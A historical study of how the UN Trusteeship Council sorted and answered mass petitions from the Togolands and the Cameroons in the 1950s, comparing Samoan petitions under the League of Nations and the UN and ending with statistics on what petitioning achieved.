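Two visiting missions toured West Africa in the second half of 1955. The first received more than 200,000 written communications in the two Togolands. After the second visited the Cameroons, about 33,000 more needed sorting.

The Trusteeship Council had never handled petitions on this scale. From its first session in 1947 to August 1956, it dealt with 2,624 petitions under its full procedure, according to the United Nations study of Article 87. At its pace in 1955 and 1956, the Council would have needed nearly seventy years to deal with the papers from the Cameroons alone. What happened to a petition therefore depended on how a few diplomats and their staff classified it.

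### The Ewe and the two Togolands

Togo was a German colony until the First World War, when Britain and France divided it. The new border ran through the lands of the Ewe people. Many other Ewe lived in the neighbouring Gold Coast, a British colony. After 1945 some campaigners wanted to bring all the Ewe under one administration, while others wanted to reunite the two Togolands. The two aims overlapped, but a reunited Togoland would have left out the Ewe of the Gold Coast and included many northerners who were not Ewe.

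The campaign had reached the United Nations by 1947. *French Togoland (1946-1960)*, a chronology from the University of Central Arkansas, records that Sylvanus Olympio, leader of the Committee of Togolese Unity, submitted a petition of grievances to the Trusteeship Council that year. He travelled to New York that December and was one of the first petitioners the Council heard in person. The 1952 visiting mission wrote a special report on unification, which the United Nations published that year. The report described local opinion in each Togoland separately and examined the Joint Council for Togoland Affairs, an advisory body for the two territories.

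Campaigners also spoke to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee. In autumn 1955 a representative of Juvento, a youth movement, told the committee that his organisation had more than 28,000 registered members in Togoland and the Gold Coast alone. He insisted that Juvento was not a political party and had never put up a candidate, according to the UN General Assembly record.

Heise (2024), in *Securitising Decolonisation*, a history of the unification campaign, calls the right of petition a privilege "unmatched by other dependent peoples" and finds that unification dominated the trusteeship system for more than a decade. The Conversation's *Ghana's secessionist conflict has its genesis in colonialism* describes how supporters used this right to publicise human rights violations, which discredited the French in particular. Anti-colonial states acknowledged the problem, but the Council's permanent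 members never seriously considered reunification.

Access did not protect the campaign's leaders at home either. French police arrested Olympio in 1954, and he lost the right to vote and stand for office.

### 200,000 messages and one ballot

Britain governed its part of Togoland together with the Gold Coast, which was approaching independence. In 1954 it invited the United Nations to find out what the people of British Togoland wanted, and said it would agree to a plebiscite if the UN wished to inquire further after the 1955 mission had reported. A 1955 United Nations paper sets out this offer. In December 1954 the Assembly asked for a special study of the question, which the regular 1955 mission carried out.

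Most of the 200,000 communications that the mission received contained slogans or short statements in favour of one political option or another. Under Rule 84 of the Council's procedure, the mission could either send a paper to the Secretary-General for circulation as a petition or treat it as information for its own use. It sent fewer than 100 to the Secretary-General.

Not replying to each petition individually is easier to defend than it looks from the figures, because the mission had come to learn about public opinion and a slogan was evidence of that opinion. The evidence was weak, though, because the number of petitions on each side also reflected how well that side had organised its supporters.

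A secret ballot was a better test of opinion. British Togoland voted on 9 May 1956, in what Heise (2021) describes as the first independence referendum held under UN supervision. About 93,000 people voted for union with the Gold Coast and 67,000 for separation. The mission had received more messages than there were votes cast, but the messages came from both Togolands and one person could send several.

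The ballot offered voters union with an independent Gold Coast, or separation and continued trusteeship until the territory's future was decided. It did not offer unification, so anyone who wanted a single Togoland had to vote for separation and hope that unification would follow. French Togoland did not vote that day. When the Trusteeship Council discussed the mission's special report, France maintained that it was not an administering authority directly concerned, even though the report also drew conclusions about French Togoland. Later in 1956 France held its own referendum there, on a new statute of autonomy.

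Supporters of unification asked the UN to revise the result or at least to consider the districts separately, since the southern districts of Ho and Kpandu had favoured separation. They warned of "serious unrest" or an "ultimate war", but the UN refused. The catalogue entry for *General Assembly, 11th session, 4th Committee, 555th meeting* (1956) shows that the Fourth Committee heard Togoland petitioners again that November. When the Gold Coast became independent as Ghana in March 1957, British Togoland joined it.

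The Conversation concludes that the UN followed the wishes of the colonial authorities and treated secession as a threat to state-building rather than an expression of self-determination. This is a fair criticism of the ballot, because the choice of options and the decision to count the territory as a whole strongly influenced the outcome. But a majority of voters chose union, and counting by district could have divided the territory again, which would have been awkward for a movement that had spent a decade objecting to partition.

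Heise argues that the movement's warnings "fell silent due to colonial distortion". The campaigners had plenty of opportunities to speak, but much less influence over the choices that the UN put to voters. They did better in French Togoland, where Olympio's party won elections supervised by a UN commissioner in 1958. Olympio became the leader of an independent Togo in 1960.

The two Togolands have been in separate countries ever since, and the plebiscite still causes resentment. In 2017, Ghanaian authorities arrested campaigners for a separate Western Togoland who had worn T-shirts marking 9 May, according to Heise.

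### A banned party's letters

The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), founded in 1948, led the main campaign for independence in the French Cameroons. It also demanded reunification with the British Cameroons, which had been part of the same German colony. Its leader, Ruben Um Nyobé, presented both demands to the Fourth Committee in 1952.

Violent clashes broke out in the spring of 1955, mostly in May. France blamed the UPC, the largest opposition movement, and dissolved it by decree on 13 July, together with its youth and women's organisations. The visiting mission arrived three months later.

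The mission refused communications that reached it through the dissolved organisations, and the senders then forwarded them to New York, mostly in large packages. It accepted others but could not look at them one by one because there were so many, although it took their contents into account "to some extent" in its report.

The number of letters explains the second decision but not the first. The mission turned away the packages because of who was delivering them, regardless of their contents. A villager whose house had been burned by soldiers might well have given a complaint to the local UPC committee, perhaps because it was the only organisation nearby that knew how to reach the mission. The mission could have accepted the packages and let the Council decide what the ban meant.

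### Two delegates and 33,026 communications

The Secretary-General could not process the papers in the usual way and asked the Trusteeship Council what to do. The Council appointed a committee of two, Australia and India, so that only one member was a trustee. The committee and UN staff went through the papers twice and finished by 4 June 1956. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Final report of the Committee on Communications from the Cameroons* (1956) puts the total at approximately 33,026.

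The committee first divided them by subject:

- requests for immediate unification and independence
- complaints about the May clashes, their aftermath and the dissolution of the UPC and its allies
- complaints about property lost in the clashes
- expressions of support for French rule
- everything else, including requests for roads, schools, clinics, lower taxes and higher cocoa prices

On the second reading, it looked for complaints specific or personal enough to need individual examination and found 629. It considered 123 of these extremely vague or plainly trivial, which left 506. Some of the 123 had no signature, or had an illegible one and no address.

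The Council followed this classification that summer. Rule 85 distinguished individual grievances from general questions and let the Council set aside communications that were "manifestly inconsequential".

| Subject | Number | What the Council decided |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, and general complaints about the clashes | About 32,400 | To take the general questions into account at the next review of the territory; on the clashes, to reaffirm an earlier resolution |
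| Specific complaints that the committee found vague or trivial | 123 | To set them aside |
| Claims for lost property | 364 | To circulate them as petitions |
| Relatives killed, wounded, imprisoned or missing | 60 | To circulate them as petitions |
| Other specific complaints and requests | 82 | To circulate them as petitions |

About one communication in 65 became a petition that the Council would examine separately. Letters praising French rule also counted as general questions, so the rules did not favor France's supporters over its opponents.

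The annual review involved real debate, but it did not answer individual petitioners. In March 1956 the agenda for the French Cameroons listed general petitions beside the mission's report and France's annual report for 1954, according to a UN Trusteeship Council record. The annual report covered the year before the clashes, but delegates raised them anyway. The Council's *693rd Meeting* (1956) records that Mr. Asha of Syria regretted the loss of life and expressed his delegation's concern about conditions since May 1955. The letters sorted that summer had to wait for the next review. The Council normally examined its African territories at its winter session, and the next one opened in March 1957, more than a year after most of the dated letters were written.

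### What people in Loum wrote

Nearly two-thirds of the property claims came from one region, Mungo. The committee summarised those from the Loum area as examples. Many of the writers there were planters, and most had addressed their letters to the mission's chairman between August and November 1955.

Many of the claims were detailed enough to check. Kwam Ignace, a planter, wrote that soldiers from Chad had searched him on the road on 29 May and taken 70,300 francs, three machetes and a penknife. He said the soldiers were escorting the chief officer of the Loum sector, so an investigator could have started by questioning that officer.

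Other claims would have needed more scrutiny. A trader named Kamga Elias put his losses at just over nine million francs. Nyambé Tonga André's list came to 150,730 francs, but someone had changed the total by hand to 500,655 without explanation. Several writers blamed "the colonialists and their lackeys" in the same words, which suggests that an organisation had helped draft the letters. Their losses could still have been real, and the letters were not all alike. An assistant carpenter, Zo'ok Pascal, blamed "the Cameroons Movement" for his losses.

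Some of these letters fitted the categories badly. Fone Mathias, a joiner, listed his wife's belongings along with his own and mentioned that she had been "killed during the incidents of May". Mvenang Michel's list included the property of a sister "shot during the incidents". The committee classed both letters as property claims, although it had a separate group for petitioners whose relatives had been killed.

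Many writers also combined personal losses with political demands. Christine Tebana, a member of the banned women's organisation, was hiding in the bush and signed with her thumbprint. In one letter she passed on her local committee's wishes for the future of the Cameroons. In another she reported that the authorities had looted and destroyed her home when they could not find her, and that she had no news of her two children, aged six and seven. She probably saw these as one complaint, but under the Council's procedure the loss of her home was sent for individual examination, while demands for independence were left to the annual review.

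By the time the Council circulated these petitions, the mission that could have checked them on the spot had left, and the next one did not come until 1958.

### Replying without an addressee

Meanwhile, the Council had been working through petitions that the UPC and its allies had sent by the ordinary route. After the Standing Committee's votes of four to two, the Council stopped addressing its resolutions on specific grievances to dissolved organisations. Under rule 85, it left their general demands to the annual review. In both cases, it could finish dealing with a petition without replying to the organisation that had sent it.

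On 17 February 1956, the UN Trusteeship Council adopted *Petitions from the General Assembly of the Union des populations du Cameroun*, a resolution covering petitions from a UPC assembly at Bafang and from various local committees. At the same meeting, France suggested notifying the individual signatories, and the Soviet delegate added that the Secretary-General could consult the Council again if too many of the notification letters came back.

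France later withdrew even this concession. By early 1958 it was refusing to consider any document prepared by a banned organisation "or by a person claiming to belong" to one, according to a later United Nations study. Britain, which governed the other part of the Cameroons, announced in December 1957 that it would not recognise or comment on petitions from UPC members or branches dated after 30 May of that year.

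The Standing Committee did not examine petitions on which a trustee had refused to comment for this reason. At the Council's session in early 1958, it left 82 petitions wholly unexamined and 28 partly unexamined. Fifty-nine more remained unexamined in the summer of 1959, over the Soviet Union's objection. The Council reported this to the General Assembly.

The duty to consult the trustees was a reason to ask France and Britain for comments, but it did not require the Standing Committee to stop when they sent none. The Assembly's Committee on South West Africa worked during the same years even though South Africa refused to cooperate with it. By waiting for comments that the trustees had said they would not send, the Standing Committee in effect let them veto petitions from their opponents.

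### A permanent sorting office

About 4,500 more communications reached the Council in the first months of 1957. In July it set up another two-member committee, the Committee on Classification of Communications, to sort everything that came in. By the summer of 1959 the committee had dealt with 13,639 communications, provisionally classifying nearly 11,800 as general petitions and about 1,150 as specific ones.

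The committee's methods were an improvement in some respects. If many people wrote about the same incident, the committee compiled their accounts word for word in one document, with their names, and sent it to the trustee with copies of every full text. Council members could read the originals and ask the Standing Committee or the Council to reproduce any of them. This preserved the evidence and saved the Council from handling the same story hundreds of times.

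The Council also told the committee to apply the new method to petitions that it had already circulated and not yet examined. There were 1,131 of these, all but 63 from the French Cameroons:

| New classification | Petitions |
|---|---|
| Still to go through the full procedure | 173 |
| General questions | 333 |
| Other communications | 78 |
| Inadmissible under the rule about courts | 547 |

Only about 15 per cent of the petitions kept their place in the queue. Some of the 506 petitions selected in 1956 may have lost theirs, since the Council had circulated them only a year earlier.

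Nearly half of the 1,131 failed because of rule 81, which normally excluded disputes that a court could decide. The rule may well have covered a claim against the administration for a burned house, but it made sense only if the courts would judge such a claim fairly. The France Cameroon Commission, set up decades later to study France's suppression of Cameroon's independence movements, found that the French had established "a racialized and inegalitarian justice system". Because the rule applied only "normally", the Council could make an exception where the courts were unfair, as Pierre Orts had done in the Baghdad case.

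### Overload or evasion?

The Council had to sort the petitions because its fourteen delegations could not have debated 33,000 letters one at a time. A petitioner with a dead relative or a ruined house also had more to gain from an individual examination than someone who had sent a slogan. The two-member committee found 506 specific complaints among papers that the mission had partly refused and partly left unread, and without that work the Council might never have seen those complaints.

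Sorting did more harm to political demands. The rules classified petitions by how specific they were, and a demand for independence is general. Thousands of people could make the same demand and receive no separate answer, while one planter who itemised his furniture was treated as an individual petitioner. Repeating a demand even weakened the case for treating each petition individually, because the Council could point to a resolution it had already adopted. Petitioners who wanted to show how widely a demand was shared were using a procedure that was not designed to measure this.

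Organised groups can produce letters in bulk, so the Council could not have solved this by counting them. In Togoland, the UN followed the mission with a supervised vote. The campaigners disliked its terms, but the vote gave political opinion a recognised weight that 200,000 slips of paper did not have. The people who wrote from the French Cameroons in 1955 got no such vote, only the Council's promise to take their demands into account at its next review.

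The Standing Committee left 141 petitions wholly unexamined in 1958 and 1959 because France and Britain refused to take part. The Council had the capacity to examine them, since it had disposed of more than that at every regular session in 1955 and 1956. The volume of petitions therefore does not explain the treatment of the UPC either.

The same United Nations study records a dispute about whether the Council properly examined even the petitions it answered. In 1959 the Soviet delegate complained that the Council had adopted resolutions on more than 700 petitions from the French Cameroons without real examination, and blamed France's failure to cooperate. France replied that it had looked into the complaints and made a special representative available. The Standing Committee's chairman said the committee had followed the rules strictly. That may have been true, but the committee could follow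 the rules without finding out what had happened.

*Temporalities of independence and closure* (Ketzmerick-Calandrino and Heise, 2025) contrasts Togoland's relatively peaceful route to independence with the violence in Cameroon, where structural conditions were similar. The handling of petitions is unlikely to explain that difference by itself. In Cameroon, the violence that people described to the mission in 1955 continued while the Council was processing their letters. The France Cameroon Commission documented a massacre of civilians at Ékité that took place on 30 and 31 December 1956, a few months after the Council agreed to circulate the 506 petitions.

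## What difference did the change of system make to one people, the Samoans?

Western Samoa is a good test of what the UN procedure added to the League's, because New Zealand governed the territory under both systems and Samoans sent a major petition under each. In 1928 the Permanent Mandates Commission rejected their complaints and condemned their spokesman. In 1947 a UN mission spent nearly eight weeks in the islands, and within months New Zealand passed a law that gave Samoans a much larger part in their own government.

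### The Mau and the deportations

New Zealand troops took Western Samoa from Germany in 1914, and the territory became a C mandate in 1920. Major-General Sir George Richardson governed it as Administrator from 1923 to 1928. Samoans objected to his orders banishing people and stripping chiefs of their titles. White residents had other grievances, including the ban on alcohol and a government scheme to market copra (dried coconut) for Samoan growers.

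In 1926 the opposition grew into a movement called the Mau, a Samoan word for "opinion". Its supporters boycotted stores, stopped cooperating with officials and organised their own administration alongside the government's.

The League's yearly review of New Zealand's reports had given little warning of this. In November 1926 Sir James Parr, New Zealand's representative in Geneva, told the Commission that the past year had been "a most successful one from every point of view" (quoted in Hassall, 2016, *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa*).

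New Zealand appointed a Royal Commission of two judges to investigate the unrest, and they largely supported Richardson. He then deported three members of the Citizens' Committee, a group of European critics. One was Olaf Nelson, a wealthy merchant and the senior elected member of the territory's Legislative Council. Newton Rowe's *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* quotes the charge that Nelson headed an organisation "the purpose of which is to secure self-government for Samoa" and which obstructed the administration by unlawful means. Richardson called on the men to disprove the charges, told them in writing that they had not, and banished Nelson for five years. Rowe had himself petitioned the League against Richardson, so his commentary is partisan, but the documents he reproduces are useful.

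In February 1928 New Zealand sent two cruisers to the islands. Landing parties arrested four hundred of the Mau's uniformed "police", who did not resist. A court sentenced each to six months in prison for intimidation, but the government released them all within weeks.

### Geneva, June 1928

The Commission had several Samoan petitions before it that summer, including one each from Nelson, Rowe and the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society. The largest carried 7,982 signatures. In his pamphlet *Samoa at Geneva*, Nelson puts the number of adult male Samoan taxpayers at about 8,500, so more than nine in ten had signed. New Zealand forwarded this petition as the rules required, and the League's Secretariat had it by 25 May, according to the Evening Post's *Samoan Petition* (1928).

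Nelson held a power of attorney from the petitioners. He travelled to Geneva, gave every member of the Commission a written commentary on what he considered Parr's misstatements, and asked to speak. The Commission refused because the League Council had decided against hearings the year before, and he could not enter the room. Lord Lugard wanted his colleagues to refuse Nelson private interviews as well, but they would not commit to that.

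Parr and Richardson addressed the Commission on 20 June. Parr said there had "never been a more complete vindication of an Administration" than the Royal Commission's report. As proof he read out a passage in which the judges said nobody had accused Richardson of acting high-handedly or arbitrarily, except in banishing Samoans, removing their titles and ordering them home from Apia, the capital. Those exceptions covered some of the most serious complaints against him, as a petitioner in the room could have pointed out.

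William Rappard, a member of the Mandates Commission, asked why the ban on alcohol, which had been in force for years, should suddenly have caused unrest. Another member asked whether white officials had joined in the complaints about it, and Richardson answered that they had not. Rowe objects that the Royal Commission's papers included a memorandum of May 1927 in which Richardson's own heads of department told him of the ban's ill effects on Samoans. The Mandates Commission had these papers, but nobody mentioned the memorandum. Prohibition was a side issue for most Samoans, and Richardson may have understood the question more narrowly than Rowe did. Still, Nelson knew the evidence well enough to have raised the point.

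In its report, reprinted in *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, the Commission sided firmly with New Zealand. It concluded that the petitioners had substantiated none of their important charges and shown no breach of the mandate. It credited Richardson with great patience, "if not perhaps always with sufficient psychological insight", and regretted that he had lacked the means to enforce the law. It accused Nelson and his associates of working by "unworthy means" on "an impressionable people", apparently out of personal ambition, and trusted that the Samoans would regain their confidence in the administration once they realised they had been misled.

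The suspicion of Nelson may have been partly justified. He was a trader, and the government was competing with traders by selling copra for Samoan growers. But the Commission condemned his character without letting him reply, and his motives do not explain why so many other people signed. Parr's explanation was that influential white men could easily get a Samoan to sign anything. Only judges appointed by New Zealand had investigated in Samoa, and they had finished before most of the signatures reached Geneva.

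The petitioners also heard the result late. Newspapers printed extracts from the report before the June session closed, and Nelson complained that New Zealand asked Samoans to accept the extracts as official. His own copy, which arrived on 22 September, showed that the Commission had given the same conclusion to the 7,982 taxpayers, the Anti-Slavery Society and Nelson himself.

The Samoans did not regain confidence in the administration. Violence broke out briefly in 1929, and the Mau's refusal to cooperate practically paralysed the government until 1936.

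Hassall, who thinks better of the League, argues that its scrutiny made New Zealand more diligent and gradually moved its officials from an imperial attitude towards one of trusteeship. He gives good examples of searching questions, such as those about regulations that made Samoan districts build main roads without pay and fined people who refused. But most of his evidence comes from the annual examinations of New Zealand's reports up to 1927. New Zealand could have become more careful in what it reported to Geneva without becoming more willing to listen to the Mau.

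### A trusteeship agreement two days late

On 28 October 1946 New Zealand gave the United Nations its draft agreement for turning the mandate into a trust territory. Two days later, the Administrator showed the draft to the Legislative Council and to the three Fautua, the highest-ranking chiefs, who served as his official advisers. One of the Fautua said that the government should not have waited until the last moment to consult the people. A member of the Legislative Council said that foreign powers had divided Samoa in 1899 and handed it to New Zealand in 1919 without asking the Samoans, and that the same thing was happening now.

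New Zealand had no legal duty to consult anyone in Samoa, but the Administrator responded to the complaint by calling a fono, or council, of all Samoa at Mulinu'u on 13 November. He handed out 180 copies of the draft in Samoan, and the representatives debated for four days with no New Zealand officials present. On 18 November they presented a petition, and they held to it through two more days of argument from the Administrator and the Prime Minister's envoy.

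The petition made three requests:

- Samoa should have self-government.
- New Zealand should act as its "Protector and Adviser", as Britain did for the nearby kingdom of Tonga.
- The division between Western Samoa and the American-ruled islands to the east should be "left in abeyance" until the two sides could meet.

It carried 106 signatures, including those of the three Fautua, the four Samoan members of the Legislative Council and ninety-eight district representatives.

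The petition did not stop the agreement. Sir Carl Berendsen told a committee of the UN General Assembly on 23 November that the Samoans did "not want an Agreement at all", but New Zealand wanted the Trusteeship Council, which did not exist yet, to deal with self-government. The Assembly approved the agreement along with seven others on 13 December, and New Zealand formally sent the petition to New York six weeks later.

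The UN mission that investigated the petition thought the late consultation had prevented any useful discussion of the draft agreement. It also thought the signatories had failed to study the text, which committed New Zealand to promoting self-government. The second criticism is a little unfair, because the signatories acknowledged in the petition that the agreement was an advance on the mandate. They wanted self-government, and the draft offered them gradual progress towards it.

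### Eight weeks in the islands

The Trusteeship Council took up the petition on 22 April 1947, the day before it approved its rules. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Twenty-First Meeting* (1947) records that Berendsen called the case unique because the petitioners were the territory's leading chiefs and were asking whether the trusteeship should continue. He urged the Council to express no opinion until it had held an inquiry in Samoa. He wanted people with practical experience of colonial administration to conduct it and to stay long enough to do it properly, unlike visitors who came for a week or two and then wrote a book.

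The Council agreed unanimously. It sent its president, Francis Sayre, with Pierre Ryckmans, a former Governor-General of the Belgian Congo, and Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator. Felix Keesing, an anthropologist from Stanford University, advised them, and Anker, the former League official, was their secretary.

The mission's report (United Nations, 1947) describes a much more thorough inquiry than most later missions carried out. The members stayed in Western Samoa from 4 July to 28 August, apart from a short trip to Tonga to see how its government worked, while the 1956 mission spent only thirteen days there. They met the people who had signed the petition, toured both main islands by car, boat and canoe and on foot, and held many interviews in private because witnesses were speaking in confidence. Two senior New Zealand officials travelled to Samoa with them and stayed in Apia for most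 of the visit.

As in 1928, some witnesses claimed that the petition did not represent ordinary Samoans. Many Europeans, and some Samoans who spoke privately, told the mission that much of the population did not want immediate self-government. Some alleged that high-ranking leaders had applied pressure. This time the mission could go from district to district and ask people their views.

The mission found one clear exception to the support for the petition, in Falealili, a district of 2,600 people. Its three leaders had signed the petition, but in July they joined their neighbours in telling the mission that education should come first. Everywhere else, Samoans greeted the visitors in the old uniform of the Mau, a blue waistcloth with a white stripe, and speakers backed the petition. The mission treated this show of unity cautiously, because Samoan custom expected people to stay silent in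 public once their leaders had announced a decision. Its members could not agree on how many opponents there were, but they agreed that the opposition was politically negligible and concerned only the timing.

The mission concluded that Samoans could not yet run a modern government without outside help. Few had any secondary education, and New Zealand had given them only minor posts. But the mission did not treat this as a reason to wait. People learned to govern by governing, it argued, and the risk of trouble was greater "if much is withheld than if much is given". Its recommendations gave Samoans part of what their leaders had asked for in a detailed plan that July:

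| Matter | Samoan leaders' plan | Mission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the government | The three Fautua | A Council of State: the three Fautua and a New Zealand High Commissioner, who would preside |
| Legislature | 41 Samoans and three or four Europeans | A smaller body with an absolute Samoan majority |
| New Zealand's veto | Limited, with a right of appeal to the United Nations | Over any measure, but New Zealand should report each use of it |
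| Plantations that New Zealand had taken from Germans | Return them to Samoa | Keep them under New Zealand management, but let communities short of land expand onto uncultivated parts |

The mission would not consider the division of Samoa at all, because its authority did not extend to the American islands.

### The law that came before the resolution

Without waiting for the Council, New Zealand's Acting Prime Minister announced a plan for a new government of Western Samoa on 27 August, while the mission was still in Apia. The mission was pleased to find the plan "so closely in line" with its own recommendations. This was unsurprising, because its members had been telling New Zealand officials and Samoan leaders in informal meetings which way their thinking was going. They worried that otherwise the Samoans would refuse every offer in case the UN later proposed a better one, and that nothing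 would change for two years.

The *Samoa Amendment Act 1947*, which the New Zealand Parliament passed on 25 November, created a Council of State, a High Commissioner and a Legislative Assembly. The old Legislative Council had four Samoan members and a majority of officials. According to the Parliament of Samoa, the new Assembly had eleven Samoan and five European members, in addition to officials and the Council of State.

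Ten days after the Act passed, the Trusteeship Council adopted its resolution on the petition. Berendsen had to explain why his government had legislated first. The Otago Daily Times's *Certain Measures* (1947) reports him as saying that the normal sequence of UN approval followed by legislation would have taken two or three years. China's delegate thought legislating first was justified. Iraq's delegate wanted the resolution to call simply for self-government, without describing it as an "increasing measure". Berendsen would not accept the words "as soon as possible" because he thought they could single out New Zealand when it was ahead of other trustees.

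In the final text, included in *Resolutions on Petitions Adopted by the Trusteeship Council* (1947), the UN Trusteeship Council endorsed the measures in the mission's report. It promised the Samoans full self-government as soon as they were "capable of assuming the responsibilities involved" and told the Secretary-General to inform the petitioners. The Act took effect on 10 March 1948, less than sixteen months after the fono at Mulinu'u.

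The mission's smaller findings received a less decisive answer. At the UN Trusteeship Council's *Eleventh Meeting* (1947), Costa Rica's delegate asked about several complaints in the report. George Laking, who had accompanied the mission for New Zealand, attributed the complaints of discrimination in hospitals to one or two old incidents and the poor village water supplies to a worldwide shortage of pipes. He also criticised the mission for reporting the hospital complaints without establishing whether they were true. The criticism was reasonable, but without such findings the Council had to rely on the trustee's word, much as the League had done. Laking also said that talks had begun about returning some plantation land near Apia.

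Full self-government took much longer. Samoans adopted a constitution in October 1960, and in 1961 the UN supervised a plebiscite in which every adult citizen could vote. The General Assembly had them vote separately on the constitution and on independence. Western Samoa became independent on 1 January 1962, a little over fifteen years after the petition.

### The two petitions compared

| Test | League, 1928 | United Nations, 1946–48 |
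|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, through New Zealand | Yes, through New Zealand |
| Hearing | In writing only; New Zealand's two representatives spoke | Yes, in Samoa, in public and in private |
| Finding | Yes, against the petitioners | Yes, largely in their favour |
| Redress | None | Partial: a new constitution, but no full self-government until 1962 and no reunification |

The Samoans' access hardly changed. They addressed their second petition to the Administrator before the UN had rules on direct petitions, and New Zealand passed it on, as it had the petition of 1928.

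### A different New Zealand

New Zealand had changed its policy before the United Nations existed, which is the main difficulty in crediting the new procedure. A Labour government took office in 1935 and the next year sent a "goodwill mission" to Samoa, made peace with the Mau and brought the banished leaders home. The League's rules on petitions were the same as in 1928, so voters in New Zealand had done more for Nelson and the other exiles than the Mandates Commission had.

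The same party was still in power in 1946, and the petition thanked it warmly. The Prime Minister, Peter Fraser, had chaired the committee on trusteeship at the San Francisco conference that founded the UN. His government asked the Trusteeship Council to investigate, and the Council made the visit conditional on New Zealand's agreement. In 1928, New Zealand had instead relied on its own judges and sent the Administrator to Geneva to defend himself. The League Council sent commissions to mandated territories when the governments concerned wanted them, so New Zealand might have obtained an outside inquiry even then if it had wanted one.

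The war had changed Samoa as well. Thousands of American troops used the islands as a base from 1942, and afterwards high prices for Samoan products brought the biggest boom in the territory's history. The petition appealed to the Atlantic Charter, the Allied declaration of 1941, for which it said "millions of lives have been sacrificed". A government that had fought for those principles would have been embarrassed to refuse a request based on them.

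The official purpose of New Zealand's rule also changed. In the charge against Nelson, self-government was the aim of a movement that was breaking the law. When the Mau prisoners demanded self-government under the British flag in 1928, officials told them the proposal was seditious, according to Rowe. Under the UN Charter and the new agreement, New Zealand had a duty to promote self-government. The Trusteeship Council could therefore judge the petition by a standard that favoured it, while the Mandates Commission had asked only whether Richardson had broken the terms of the mandate.

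Finally, the two groups of petitioners had different standing with the government. In 1928 the Mau was boycotting it, and Parr could portray the Mau's best-known spokesman, a banished merchant, as an agitator. The 1946 petitioners were government advisers, and Berendsen vouched for them.

### How much did the procedure explain?

The procedure probably explains most of the difference in what the two supervisors learned. Both heard that a few leaders were speaking for people who did not share their views. The Mandates Commission had to either accept New Zealand's word or disbelieve a government, and it described a mass movement as the work of a few schemers. The UN mission was able to test the claim, and it traced the demand for self-government to resentments that went back to German rule, long before Nelson's campaign. Going to Samoa was not enough by itself, since the Royal Commission had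 gone there too. It also mattered that New Zealand had not appointed the visitors of 1947.

The effect on redress is much less certain. The mission acknowledged that New Zealand was already considering reforms before it arrived. The New Zealand Gazette's *Government Address on International Relations and Defence* records that the government had told Parliament that the change to trusteeship would probably require an amendment to the Samoa Act. The government then passed the new law before the Council had voted. This suggests that it would have acted anyway.

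But Labour had governed Samoa for more than ten years without giving Samoans a majority in the legislature. The war explains some of that delay, but not the years before it. The petition and the mission seem to have sped up the change. According to the United Nations report, the demand for immediate self-government became definite only after Samoans learned that the visitors were coming. The mission quoted an observer connected with the New Zealand government who thought that the petition, the meetings and the mission's appointment had given the movement a momentum that "even the leaders could not stop". The timing supports this account, although the mission had an interest in believing that its visit mattered. The Samoan leaders drew up their detailed plan because the visitors asked for one, and New Zealand announced its own about a month later.

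The UN procedure most likely made New Zealand, a sympathetic trustee, move sooner and further than it had planned. How much sooner and further can be established only from the government files in Wellington, which would show what ministers intended to offer before April 1947. The procedure could do much less where the trustee was hostile, as in the French Cameroons a decade later under the same Charter. It could do nothing about the eastern Samoan islands, which the United States did not hold as a trustee and which are still American territory.

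## How often did petitioning change what a trustee did?

The Trusteeship Council dealt with about 19,000 petitions between 1947 and 1966, according to the United Nations. The Samoan petition of 1946 was one of them, but it is a poor guide to how the others fared because it had unusual advantages. The trustee was sympathetic, and the petitioners were the trustee's own advisers.

### What the Council counted

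According to the United Nations studies of Article 87, about 4,500 of these petitions contained individual grievances and went through the full procedure. The other 14,600 or so were general or anonymous. The table gives the figures by territory for the Council's first nine years and its last busy years.

| Territory | Individual, 1947–56 | General, 1947–56 | Individual, 1960–66 | General, 1960–66 |
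|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Cameroons | 703 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| British Cameroons | 84 | 3 | 138 | 1,997 |
| Both Cameroons | 34 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| French Togoland | 289 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| British Togoland | 165 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Togolands | 276 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Somaliland | 704 | 111 | 307 | 114 |
| Tanganyika | 184 | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | 70 | 15 | 48 | 154 |
| Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
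| Pacific Islands | 30 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Nauru | 19 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| New Guinea | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Western Samoa | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The system as a whole | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2,624 | 416 | 536 | 2,292 |

Between 1957 and 1959, the Council dealt with a further 1,332 individual petitions and 11,860 general ones, according to the United Nations.

In the first period, six out of every seven individual petitions came from the Cameroons, the Togolands and Somaliland. People in New Guinea sent ten in nine years. As under the League, people petitioned most where they had organisations to help them, so these figures are weak evidence of where trustees behaved worst.

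### Answers and results

The tables also do not show how many petitioners obtained anything. Some answers came too late to help much. When the Council met in January 1960, it had 393 individual petitions on its agenda and adopted resolutions on three. It dropped 95 individual petitions and 1,948 general petitions from the French Cameroons because the territory had just become independent. It postponed the remaining 295 individual petitions because the trustees had not sent special representatives.

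The postponed petitions included 127 from Somaliland. The Council dealt with 307 individual petitions from Somaliland at its next session, which ran from 14 April to 30 June. Somaliland became independent on 1 July, so Italy had at most eleven weeks to act on anything the Council recommended.

Independence satisfied petitioners who had asked for it, but the Council also closed the case of a person who wanted France to pay for a burned house, even though independence in itself did nothing to meet that claim.

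There were few enough petitions after 1961 to trace what the Trusteeship Council did with them. According to the United Nations, the Council examined thirty between 1962 and 1966 and adopted a resolution on one. Over the next three years it examined seven from New Guinea and passed no judgement on any of them. In 1961 the Soviet delegate had called the examination of petitions "a mere formality" that often ended with the Council pointing the petitioner to the trustee's observations. He regularly criticised the trustees, but the United Nations gives a similar description of the petitions committee's usual drafts.

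Counting resolutions can also miss cases where petitioners got what they wanted. In the 1960s Hammer DeRoburt, Head Chief of Nauru, sent three petitions about talks with the trustees on the island's phosphate deposits, mainly to get the talks resumed. According to the United Nations, the talks had taken place by the time the Council examined the petitions in 1967, so he proposed withdrawing them and the Council took no action. It is unclear whether his petitions helped to bring the talks about.

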